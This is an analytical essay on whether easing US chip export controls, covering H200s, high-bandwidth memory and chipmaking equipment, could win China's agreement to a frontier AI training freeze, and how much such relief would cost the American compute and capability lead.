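
Amodei has argued for years that export controls are compatible with caution about AI. Asked by ChinaTalk in 2025 how he squared his support for controls with the AI safety community's warnings about racing, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*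 (Amodei 2026), summarises his plan for China as international coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore defends controls alongside pacing, though others could use the same reasoning to defend controls alongside a freeze.

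Simple arithmetic shows why the argument has force. Suppose that a forbidden training run would take three months on all American compute. With a tenth as much compute, China would need two and a half years, or more than twelve years if it could hide only a fifth of its chips from inspectors. If easing the controls cut the compute gap to two to one, an open Chinese breakout would take six months and a hidden one two and a half years. American intelligence agencies would have far less time to detect a hidden run, and American laboratories would have less time to catch up. More efficient algorithms would shorten all these times, which makes a large margin more attractive to Washington.

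China would have no such protection against the United States. American laboratories could finish the same forbidden run in three months, and China would then need two and a half years to match it. The controls make a freeze riskier for China to join, because they leave the United States, the stronger party, free to quit whenever it likes. The Chinese government might not accept a gap wide enough to make Americans feel safe. Easing the controls would move some of the risk from China to the United States.

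Phillips-Robins and Tan's plan for selling chips would deliberately keep this gap in place by holding the compute ratio steady. That makes sense as a guard against breakout, because the United States would know roughly how much warning to expect. But if the plan accompanied a lasting freeze, it would also deliberately lock China into second place.

One response is that China will eventually have to accept the terms it is given. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of the controls, quotes a supporter who hoped to isolate adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The essay disagrees, arguing that no safety rules can be globally acceptable without China and that the controls have blocked progress towards them. It gives little evidence that the controls prevented such rules, and the US and China have since agreed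 to a dialogue with the controls in force. But a dialogue requires much less of Beijing than a freeze would, so the agreement is weak evidence that China would accept a freeze while the controls remain in place.

Monitoring could in principle replace a compute gap as protection for both governments. If inspectors could see every large cluster in both countries, they could spot a breakout within days, and the size of each side's chip stock would matter less. Without such monitoring, Washington would still value the controls as insurance, and Beijing would still have reason to object to them.

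### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have often complained about the chip controls, and they reacted badly to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. They have reportedly asked Washington at least once to ease a control on AI hardware. They have not publicly made removing the controls a condition for joining a freeze.

On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry answered a question about Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun warned against confrontation and vicious competition, then called for "open and inclusive development of AI". He did not mention chips in the remarks Xinhua carried. China's Commerce Ministry was sharper, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) noted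 that the ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Neither ministry said what China would want in exchange for slowing down.

State media made the connection to chips more directly. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", ABC News reported. The paper also quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, who complained that Amodei admitted pacing would require China's cooperation yet called for limits on its chips, computing power and models. This is close to the lock-in argument, but he was pointing out a contradiction and did not propose a trade. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research body, put Beijing's likely question more neutrally: if Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier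 safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Other commentary suggests that easing the controls might not remove the suspicion. In the article that Sputnik republished on 24 September, Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". Someone who believes this will doubt an American freeze whether or not the US sells China chips. Commentary in a state-run newspaper shows which arguments the authorities are content to see in print, though it does not commit the government.

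In their statements of 17 November, Chinese officials addressed the new rule on remote access but did not mention a freeze. Guo accused Washington of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Commerce Ministry firmly opposed the rule, asked Washington to resolve the matter through consultation and warned of countermeasures. A ministry spokesperson had used similar language on 4 June, after an earlier American move to close loopholes in the chip rules, saying that American abuse of export controls had seriously undermined global semiconductor supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

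After the November rule, Beijing also kept the dispute within trade. On 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was maintaining the trade truce but keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips went further. The threat he described was to cut off minerals and did not involve cooperation on AI safety.

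The clearest case of China seeking relief on AI hardware is its reported request on high-bandwidth memory. In August 2025 the risk-intelligence firm RANE wrote that the Chinese government was reportedly pressing Washington to ease its controls on this memory as part of trade talks. RANE noted that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips had more processing power than Nvidia's H20 but less memory bandwidth, largely because of those controls. More memory would therefore have helped China improve its own chips, whereas buying H20s would have kept it dependent on Nvidia. In June 2025 Chinese negotiators had also insisted that Washington lift its controls on chip-design software, which it did.

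Beijing made these demands in a negotiation over tariffs and rare earths. RANE expected it to tie any further requests to a Trump–Xi meeting or to large purchases of American goods. Nobody suggested that China would limit its own AI development in return, so the memory request is not evidence that Beijing has said what it would want in exchange for a freeze.

By the following spring, the subject had apparently dropped down the agenda. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer saw easing the controls as a top priority, since the controls also push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Greer gave one side's account of one meeting, and Beijing objected loudly to the new rule six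 months later. Still, if Beijing had regarded the controls as the main obstacle to an AI agreement, it would have had strong reason to raise them at a summit where AI was on the agenda.

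## What relief is worth to Beijing

Chinese officials have never said what they would want in return for joining a freeze, so the best guide is how they respond when American technology is offered. The longest test so far is the H200. Trump allowed sales of the chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, but the Chinese government kept nearly all H200s out of the country for most of the following year.

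### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

Beijing had already turned against the weaker H20. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the White House promised Nvidia licences for it, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. Officials then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and later that year told data centres built with state money to use Chinese AI chips.

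The state controls H200 imports more directly. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

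Beijing then relented a little. According to press reports collected in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared roughly ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), or up to 100,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing was therefore willing to accept at most a little over a quarter of what Washington would allow.

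Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips began in August, but most of the chips weren't reaching the mainland in the autumn. On 19 September Stan wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking them, under an outdated headline saying that none had shipped. Two months later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance there, although the city lacked the electricity to run the chips.

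As of 17 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain why. Possible reasons include Beijing's import limits and the political mood in Washington, where Nvidia had become a target.

The Chinese government left the 600,000 chips in storage in Hong Kong even though China's leading companies wanted them. Together, the chips could carry out a training run of 10^27 operations, the ceiling Aguirre proposed, in about seven weeks. If Beijing was only feigning indifference to get better chips, it went without a lot of computing power to do so.

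### A temporary gap or permanent dependence

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing prefers a temporary gap in chip quality to permanent reliance on the United States. The authorities accept that Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's, will remain worse for training models for a time, because Washington could exploit China's dependence on American chips whenever it liked. MacCarthy concludes that the controls only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency, and he favours relaxing them.

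That push is much older than the chip controls. In 2015 the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for replacing foreign components, including chips. A state investment fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in its third round in 2024. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. The same month, Washington showed the danger of relying on foreign chips when its licence requirement for the H20 left companies that had planned around the chip without new supplies. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, gives Beijing another reason to worry because it would require businesses to track their chips to catch smugglers.

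MacCarthy's account of Beijing's motives fits its behaviour well, but his conclusion about the controls is too strong. A government that lost nothing from them would have had no reason to let in even 20,000 H200s for training. His argument also weakens the case for trading chips for a freeze. If Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips, Washington may have good reasons to relax the controls, but it can't expect much in return.

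### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies have been asking for more chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research.

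Black-market prices support them. AsiaOne reported that in late October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, around $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Some of the rise may have come from speculation, because traders later began to stockpile chips for fear of an American crackdown. But H200s were scarce on the mainland while hundreds of thousands of them sat in Hong Kong, so Beijing was largely responsible for the H200 shortage, and further American easing would not have ended it. Blackwell chips are different because Washington has never licensed their sale to China, so Beijing has never had to decide whether to let them in.

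Smugglers have met some of the demand. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say a substantial portion reached China. The defendants have not been convicted.

Renting is a larger and mostly legal source of compute. Over the past two years, Chinese internet companies have built data centres in Southeast Asia, partly to serve local shoppers and partly to get around the export ban, according to an industry expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Thailand alone approved a $24.8 billion project for TikTok, which ByteDance owns. When the Huang scandal broke, Chinese companies expected tighter rules and hurried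 to reserve foreign capacity first. One major cloud provider discussed whether to secure Nvidia chips overseas, and smaller laboratories considered approaching operators in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). The November rule on remote access followed within days.

Chinese companies and the state disagree about Nvidia's chips because they face different risks. ByteDance may lose customers this year if it buys Huawei chips while Alibaba and Tencent buy Nvidia's. If all three buy from Nvidia, each is better off for now, but Huawei loses the orders that would fund better chips and the programmers who would improve its software. China is then more exposed to an American cut-off. No single company has much reason to prevent this, so the government rations imports. Yicai Global quoted an industry insider who expected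 new data centres in China to use domestic servers next year, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns.

Parts of the Chinese state want Nvidia's chips too. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, a public institution with close ties to the Chinese military, bought several H200s although it is on an American blacklist. Asked about the purchase, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). But the central government decides how many chips to import, and it would decide whether to sign a freeze. The companies' eagerness matters to a negotiator only as far as they can persuade that government.

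Beijing has not publicly restricted rented compute as it has chip imports, and it threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted renting in November. It probably finds renting less troubling than importing. Chinese law limits the transfer of customers' data abroad, so companies are more likely to use foreign data centres for training and for overseas users, which leaves Huawei most of the work of running models inside China. A company that loses access to rented compute also keeps any model it has already trained. Beijing's threat in November may also have been an objection to one more American restriction rather than a defence of rented compute in particular.

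### How a freeze would change the value

Beijing's current policy lets companies use some Nvidia chips for training but says they should prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). A halt to frontier training would end the one use for which Beijing makes an exception, leaving the chips useful mainly for inference, which it wants to reserve for domestic suppliers. An offer of Nvidia H200s in exchange for a halt would therefore be worth very little to the Chinese government, even though Alibaba or Tencent might welcome it.

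Chinese technology companies would welcome relief because they need a great deal of compute to serve customers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with export rules. At list prices the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Such cards are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. These are orders, not deliveries, but they suggest that a freeze on training would leave much of the companies' demand for compute intact.

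A freeze would also make it easier for Beijing to pursue self-reliance. At present, American laboratories can move further ahead every year that Chinese laboratories wait for Huawei to improve. If the best American models stopped improving, China would lose much less by waiting, and Beijing would have even less reason to accept foreign chips in the meantime.

If the freeze had an end date, Beijing would also consider what it could do once training resumed. Suppose the freeze lasts two years and the speed of the best chips doubles in that time. A chip China buys on the first day will be half as fast as the newest one when the freeze ends, and will have used up two years of its working life, but a production line China orders on the first day could by then be making new chips every month. Beijing should therefore value chipmaking equipment more than finished chips at the start of a freeze.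 Near the end it might want finished chips again, because they could go straight into training.

If a deal paced AI development, or capped it at a level high enough to allow serious training runs, finished chips would keep more of their present value to Beijing. It could keep allowing imports of them for training while it built up its own chip industry. So an offer of finished chips would be worth most to Beijing in a deal that asked for the mildest limits on China's AI.

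### What Beijing can get without a freeze

China can also obtain relief by withholding minerals. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which go into car motors, weapons and the machines in chip factories. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with Trump, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within two months some carmakers, including Ford, had halted production lines. In negotiations that June, Beijing got Washington to drop its new controls on chip-design software. In October China announced much wider controls, under which officials would review exports of rare earths for making advanced chips case by case. It suspended these controls a few weeks later as part of the standstill.

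Beijing had obtained this relief by resuming exports it had only recently restricted. That is a far smaller concession than stopping its best laboratories from training new models. If Chinese negotiators think they can get the November rule on remote access removed the same way, they will not offer a freeze in exchange.

In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". She thought that Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration, and that Xi's officials should negotiate "night and day" with its friendlier members before the G20 summit in Miami in December. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, which gives Beijing an early chance to bargain over the restrictions without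 discussing frontier AI.

But the relief Beijing has won by restricting minerals has mostly been from controls Washington had just imposed, such as the software controls and the affiliates rule. Beijing has had less success with older restrictions. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. China has since suspended its ban, while the memory controls remain. The 2022 equipment controls have also remained in place through every round of trade talks.

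The H200 is the main exception. Washington had barred its sale to China for about two years before Trump allowed it, after trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Huang. This was Beijing's greatest success in loosening an old control, but it did not much want the chips and turned most of them away.

Mineral pressure may also become less effective. Each time China uses it, American and allied governments have more reason to pay for mines, refineries and magnet factories elsewhere, though these take years to build. With Huang gone, Chinese negotiators have lost an unusually persuasive advocate in Washington. MacCarthy expects both Congress and the administration to tighten the controls. If they do, Beijing can expect fewer unconditional concessions, and conditional relief will look somewhat better.

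### What Beijing might pay for

Beijing would concede almost nothing for more H200s, since it has already refused most of those available to it. Blackwell chips would interest it more, because Chinese companies clearly want them and have no comparable domestic product. But they would bring the same dependence on US suppliers as the H200, and Beijing would probably ration them in the same way. They might improve an offer that already included something else.

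Access to rented compute is worth more, at least under a freeze that leaves some training legal. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia has temporarily suspended server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries because of the new rule. The loss to Chinese companies could therefore soon be large. But Beijing regards the rule as a breach of the trade truce and would expect Washington to withdraw it in exchange for continued mineral exports, or for nothing.

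High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment are the most likely candidates for a real trade. They would help China build its own chips, which is the aim of its self-reliance policy, and Beijing has not been able to get them by threatening mineral supplies. It reportedly asked for the controls on memory to be eased in 2025. Its interest in equipment would depend on the machine. Since 2025 the government has reportedly required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, so it would not want large imports of tools that local firms can already make. It would be much keener on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip. Only ASML sells them, and it has never been able to ship one to China. Washington could not offer them on its own, because the Dutch government decides whether to license the export.

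Nobody in Beijing has said that a freeze would be worth accepting, even for these machines. The machines would more likely sway a government that already saw some advantage in stopping, perhaps because it feared the technology or expected to fall further behind. Beijing would also consider how long the relief would last. By MacCarthy's reasoning, a supply that Washington can cut off at will is itself a weakness, so Beijing would place much less value on anything that came with a threat of withdrawal. It would concede the most for machines it could keep running without American help, which are also the goods Washington would find hardest to take back if China broke the freeze.

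## What relief would cost the American lead

Beijing would probably value relief on memory and chipmaking equipment most. That relief may also shrink the American lead the most, because it would raise Chinese chip output year after year. How much the lead would shrink depends on whether it is measured in compute or capability. Easing the controls would narrow the compute gap, measured as a ratio, within months or a few years. The effect on the capability gap, measured as the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, is much less certain.

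### How large the two gaps are

Recent estimates put the US lead over China in AI compute at between 7 and 12 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses about nine. Dan Wang gives roughly seven in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, and Phillips-Robins and Tan give the highest range, 9 to 12. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had landed in the United States and about 10% in China, also a ratio of about seven to one. That count is based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents.

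Smuggled chips are also hard to count. Nanos and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be 750,000 to a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The mismatch alone proves little, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

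The capability gap is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the best open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

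The lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so the three-month figure partly depends on when Raschka measured it. He also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The actual American lead could therefore be larger, or smaller if Chinese companies are also holding back their best work.

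Other measures give longer lags. Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Wang thinks American laboratories lead by six to nine months overall. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation.

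Some supporters of the controls expect a much larger lead if Washington tightens them. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, giving up the chance to tighten the controls would be a large concession in itself. But the forecast combines two policies, and the government could act against distillation while easing the chip controls.

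America's sevenfold or ninefold advantage in compute has produced a lead of only months, partly because that compute is split among several companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15% and OpenAI's at 5 to 10%. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio.

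Extra compute also brings diminishing returns in research. A laboratory can run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If this square-root rule also applied to whole countries, which is doubtful, a compute gap of 17 to 1 would make American research about four times as fast as Chinese research, and a gap of 5 to 1 a little over twice as fast.

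### Chinese chips and American ones

The best-known comparison of chip output is from December 2025. Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the performance of each chip from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and multiplied it by the number he expected each company to make. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and would make 50% more in each of the next two years. For Huawei he used two cases:

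| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the middle case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1% by 2027, even as Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire projected that Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

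A year on, McGuire's view of chip quality has held up fairly well. In 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The number of chips is less certain. McGuire also compared only Nvidia and Huawei, leaving out China's other chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

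Still, 4% of Nvidia's output means a ratio of 25 to 1 in new chips, far wider than the 7 or 12 to 1 in available compute. Chinese firms make up much of the difference with American chips they have bought, rented or smuggled. So Chinese compute now depends more on how many American chips Chinese firms can get than on how many chips Huawei makes.

Easing controls on high-bandwidth memory could let Huawei make many more AI chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million AI dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of this memory. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million would be enough for 750,000 chips. With unlimited memory, Huawei might have made about three times as many chips that year. That could overstate the lasting effect, because some of the 2025 chips may have used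 dies from the nearly three million that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

The January 2026 cap limits H200 exports to China to half of American sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, assumes American sales of a little under two million for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip combined. That puts the cap at about 890,000 chips, less than half of Phillips-Robins and Tan's upper figure. The paper estimates that 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026, and its capacity to run models by even more. With 280,000 of them, DeepSeek would have matched xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March.

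The percentage is so high because IAPS's baseline for China's compute is low. If 890,000 chips are a 250% increase, that baseline must be equivalent to about 350,000 H200s. The smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues describe would exceed that on their own. If China had the equivalent of another million H200s, the same sale would raise its compute by about two-thirds. Beijing also planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips, which by IAPS's method would add less than 60%.

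A shortage of money could also limit what China does with relief. McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors on AI data centres. He thought the Chinese companies spent little because they could not get chips. If so, relief would lead them to invest much more. Anthropic, which also opposes relief, wrote that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. If that is right, the gap would stay wide even without the controls.

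### Two scenarios for 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published the most useful forecast for estimating how much relief would reduce the American lead. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two American policies.

In the transactional scenario, which routes Chinese renters through the large US cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, and the gap doubles in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Rhodium Group assumes in both scenarios that Washington shuts down smuggling and unregulated renting, so its transactional scenario involves much tighter control than simply easing the rules would.

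By 2030 the result depends heavily on Chinese factories:

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Neither scenario includes a freeze. If American laboratories stopped frontier training, American companies might order fewer chips while Chinese factories kept expanding, and all four ratios could be lower. A treaty might also limit how many chips either country could install.

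Rhodium Group thinks a muddle is more likely than either scenario, with Washington too worried about Chinese retaliation to enforce the rules fully and too divided to settle on selling. If so, comparing relief with the strict scenario overstates how much of its lead the United States would give up in a deal, because it would already lose part of that lead through patchy enforcement.

### From a ratio to years

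A ratio is hard to weigh against a two-year pause, so it helps to convert it into time. If American compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it was *g*^*t* times smaller *t* years ago. To find when the United States had only as much compute as China has now, set *g*^*t* equal to the gap and solve for *t*:

years of growth = ln(gap) ÷ ln(annual growth)

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a gap of 17 to 1 equals about 3.1 years of growth (ln 17 / ln 2.5 = 2.83 / 0.916). A gap of 5 to 1 equals about 1.8 years, and 3 to 1 about 1.2.

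Relief then shortens the American lead by about 1.3 years of compute growth if Chinese production stays weak, and by about 0.6 years if it grows fast. The loss is smaller in the second case because Chinese factories would have closed much of the gap anyway.

Rhodium Group's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much of its lead the US would lose by easing the controls on memory and equipment. If Washington kept every restriction on chips and rented compute but sold China the equipment, and Chinese production went from weak to fast as a result, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. The US would lose 1.3 years of its lead, the same as under the whole transactional policy with weak production. If Washington adopted that policy and also sold the equipment, the gap would fall to 3 to 1 and the loss would be 1.9 years. These losses are upper limits, since Chinese production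 might grow fast without American equipment or stay weak with it.

You's figure measures sales of new chips, while Rhodium Group's gap covers all chips in use. With steady growth the two rise at about the same rate, and Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that installed compute had grown 2.6 times in a year, close to You's figure. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, relief would shorten the American lead by about 1.0 or 0.4 years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, perhaps because money or electricity ran short, the same ratios would shorten the lead by 3.0 or 1.3 years, because compute takes longer to replace when the industry is growing slowly.

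These figures measure years of chip growth and don't predict how far Chinese models would fall behind. By the same formula, today's gap of 7 to 1 equals 2.1 years, but Chinese models trail by only three to nine months, partly because a follower needs less compute than a leader. If the ratio between those two lags stayed the same, losing 1.3 years of chip growth would shorten the American lead in models by two to six months, and losing 0.6 years would shorten it by one to two and a half months.

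How much the American lead depends on chips could also change quickly. Anthropic expects compute to matter more as models do more of the research. But Parrack warns that a rival who steals an American model's parameters could close much of the gap overnight, regardless of how many chips it had. Parrack adds that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A thief would still need compute to run the stolen model, so the controls would limit how widely China could use it.

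### If the freeze holds, ends or breaks

The same chips would reduce the American lead by very different amounts depending on what happened to the agreement. The table compares relief with strict enforcement, using Rhodium Group's ratios for 2030. For a breakout, it uses the earlier example of a forbidden training run that would take three months on all American compute.

| What happens | Cost of relief if Chinese production stays weak | Cost of relief if it grows fast |
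|---|---|---|
| The freeze holds | American advantage in AI use falls from 17 to 1 to 5 to 1 | It falls from 5 to 1 to 3 to 1 |
| The freeze ends on schedule in 2030 | 1.3 years of compute growth | 0.6 years |
| China breaks out | American time to respond falls from 48 months to 12 | It falls from 12 months to 6 |

If the freeze on training holds, relief would shrink the US advantage in running models but not its lead in their quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the main American advantage is in running models, because more compute means more AI workers. Parrack makes a similar argument and thinks a nine-to-one advantage would let the United States field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more AI than China everywhere else. At three to one, it could still field those defenders but would have little AI left over.

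The advantage shrinks faster under a mild agreement that still allows research. Parrack supposes that China spends half its compute on research and the United States matches that amount. If the United States starts with nine units of compute to China's one, it has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. A starting ratio of 5 to 1 leaves 9 to 1, and a starting ratio of 3 to 1 leaves 5 to 1.

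When the freeze ended on schedule, China would enter the new race with whatever it had gained from relief. The United States would lose less of its lead if the pause were shorter. Under Rhodium Group's two policies, the gap in 2027 would be 12 to 1 or 7 to 1. That difference equals about 0.6 years of growth, less than half of what it would be in 2030 if Chinese production stays weak. Ending the pause that early would also leave China little time to produce chips with new equipment.

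If China broke out of the freeze, work that would take American laboratories three months would take China three months multiplied by the gap. American laboratories could still draw level by starting three months before China finished, so Washington would have all but the last three months of China's project to notice and respond. With a gap of 17 to 1, that is four years, and the United States could be very slow and still win. With a gap of 3 to 1, it is six months, which is not much time to detect a secret project, agree that it is a breach and restart laboratories.

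A breakout could be more dangerous than national chip totals suggest, because real projects would not use a whole country's chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an early 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that national totals matter less than how much compute China can concentrate in one laboratory. It projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, 14.3 million against 4.6 million, but that China could still match the largest American training runs of the time. If China put three-fifths of its compute into a breakout, and the largest American company had a fifth of the American total, the company's lead over the Chinese project would be a third of the national gap. A national gap of 17 to 1 would still leave the company with almost six times as much compute as the project, while a gap of 3 to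 1 would leave the two equal. Washington could ask American companies to pool their chips, but that would take time.

To compare the cases, give each a probability and a cost in years of lead:

expected cost = (chance the freeze holds × cost if it holds) + (chance it ends on schedule × cost if it ends) + (chance of breakout × cost of breakout)

If the freeze holds, the loss to the American lead is assumed to be zero, which ignores China's gains from running more models. If the freeze ends on schedule and Chinese production is weak, the loss is 1.3 years. If the freeze breaks, the worst case is that a breakout succeeds only because of relief and wipes out the whole 3.1-year lead that strict controls would have preserved. Using that worst case, and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three outcomes, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 3.1, or about 0.7 years.

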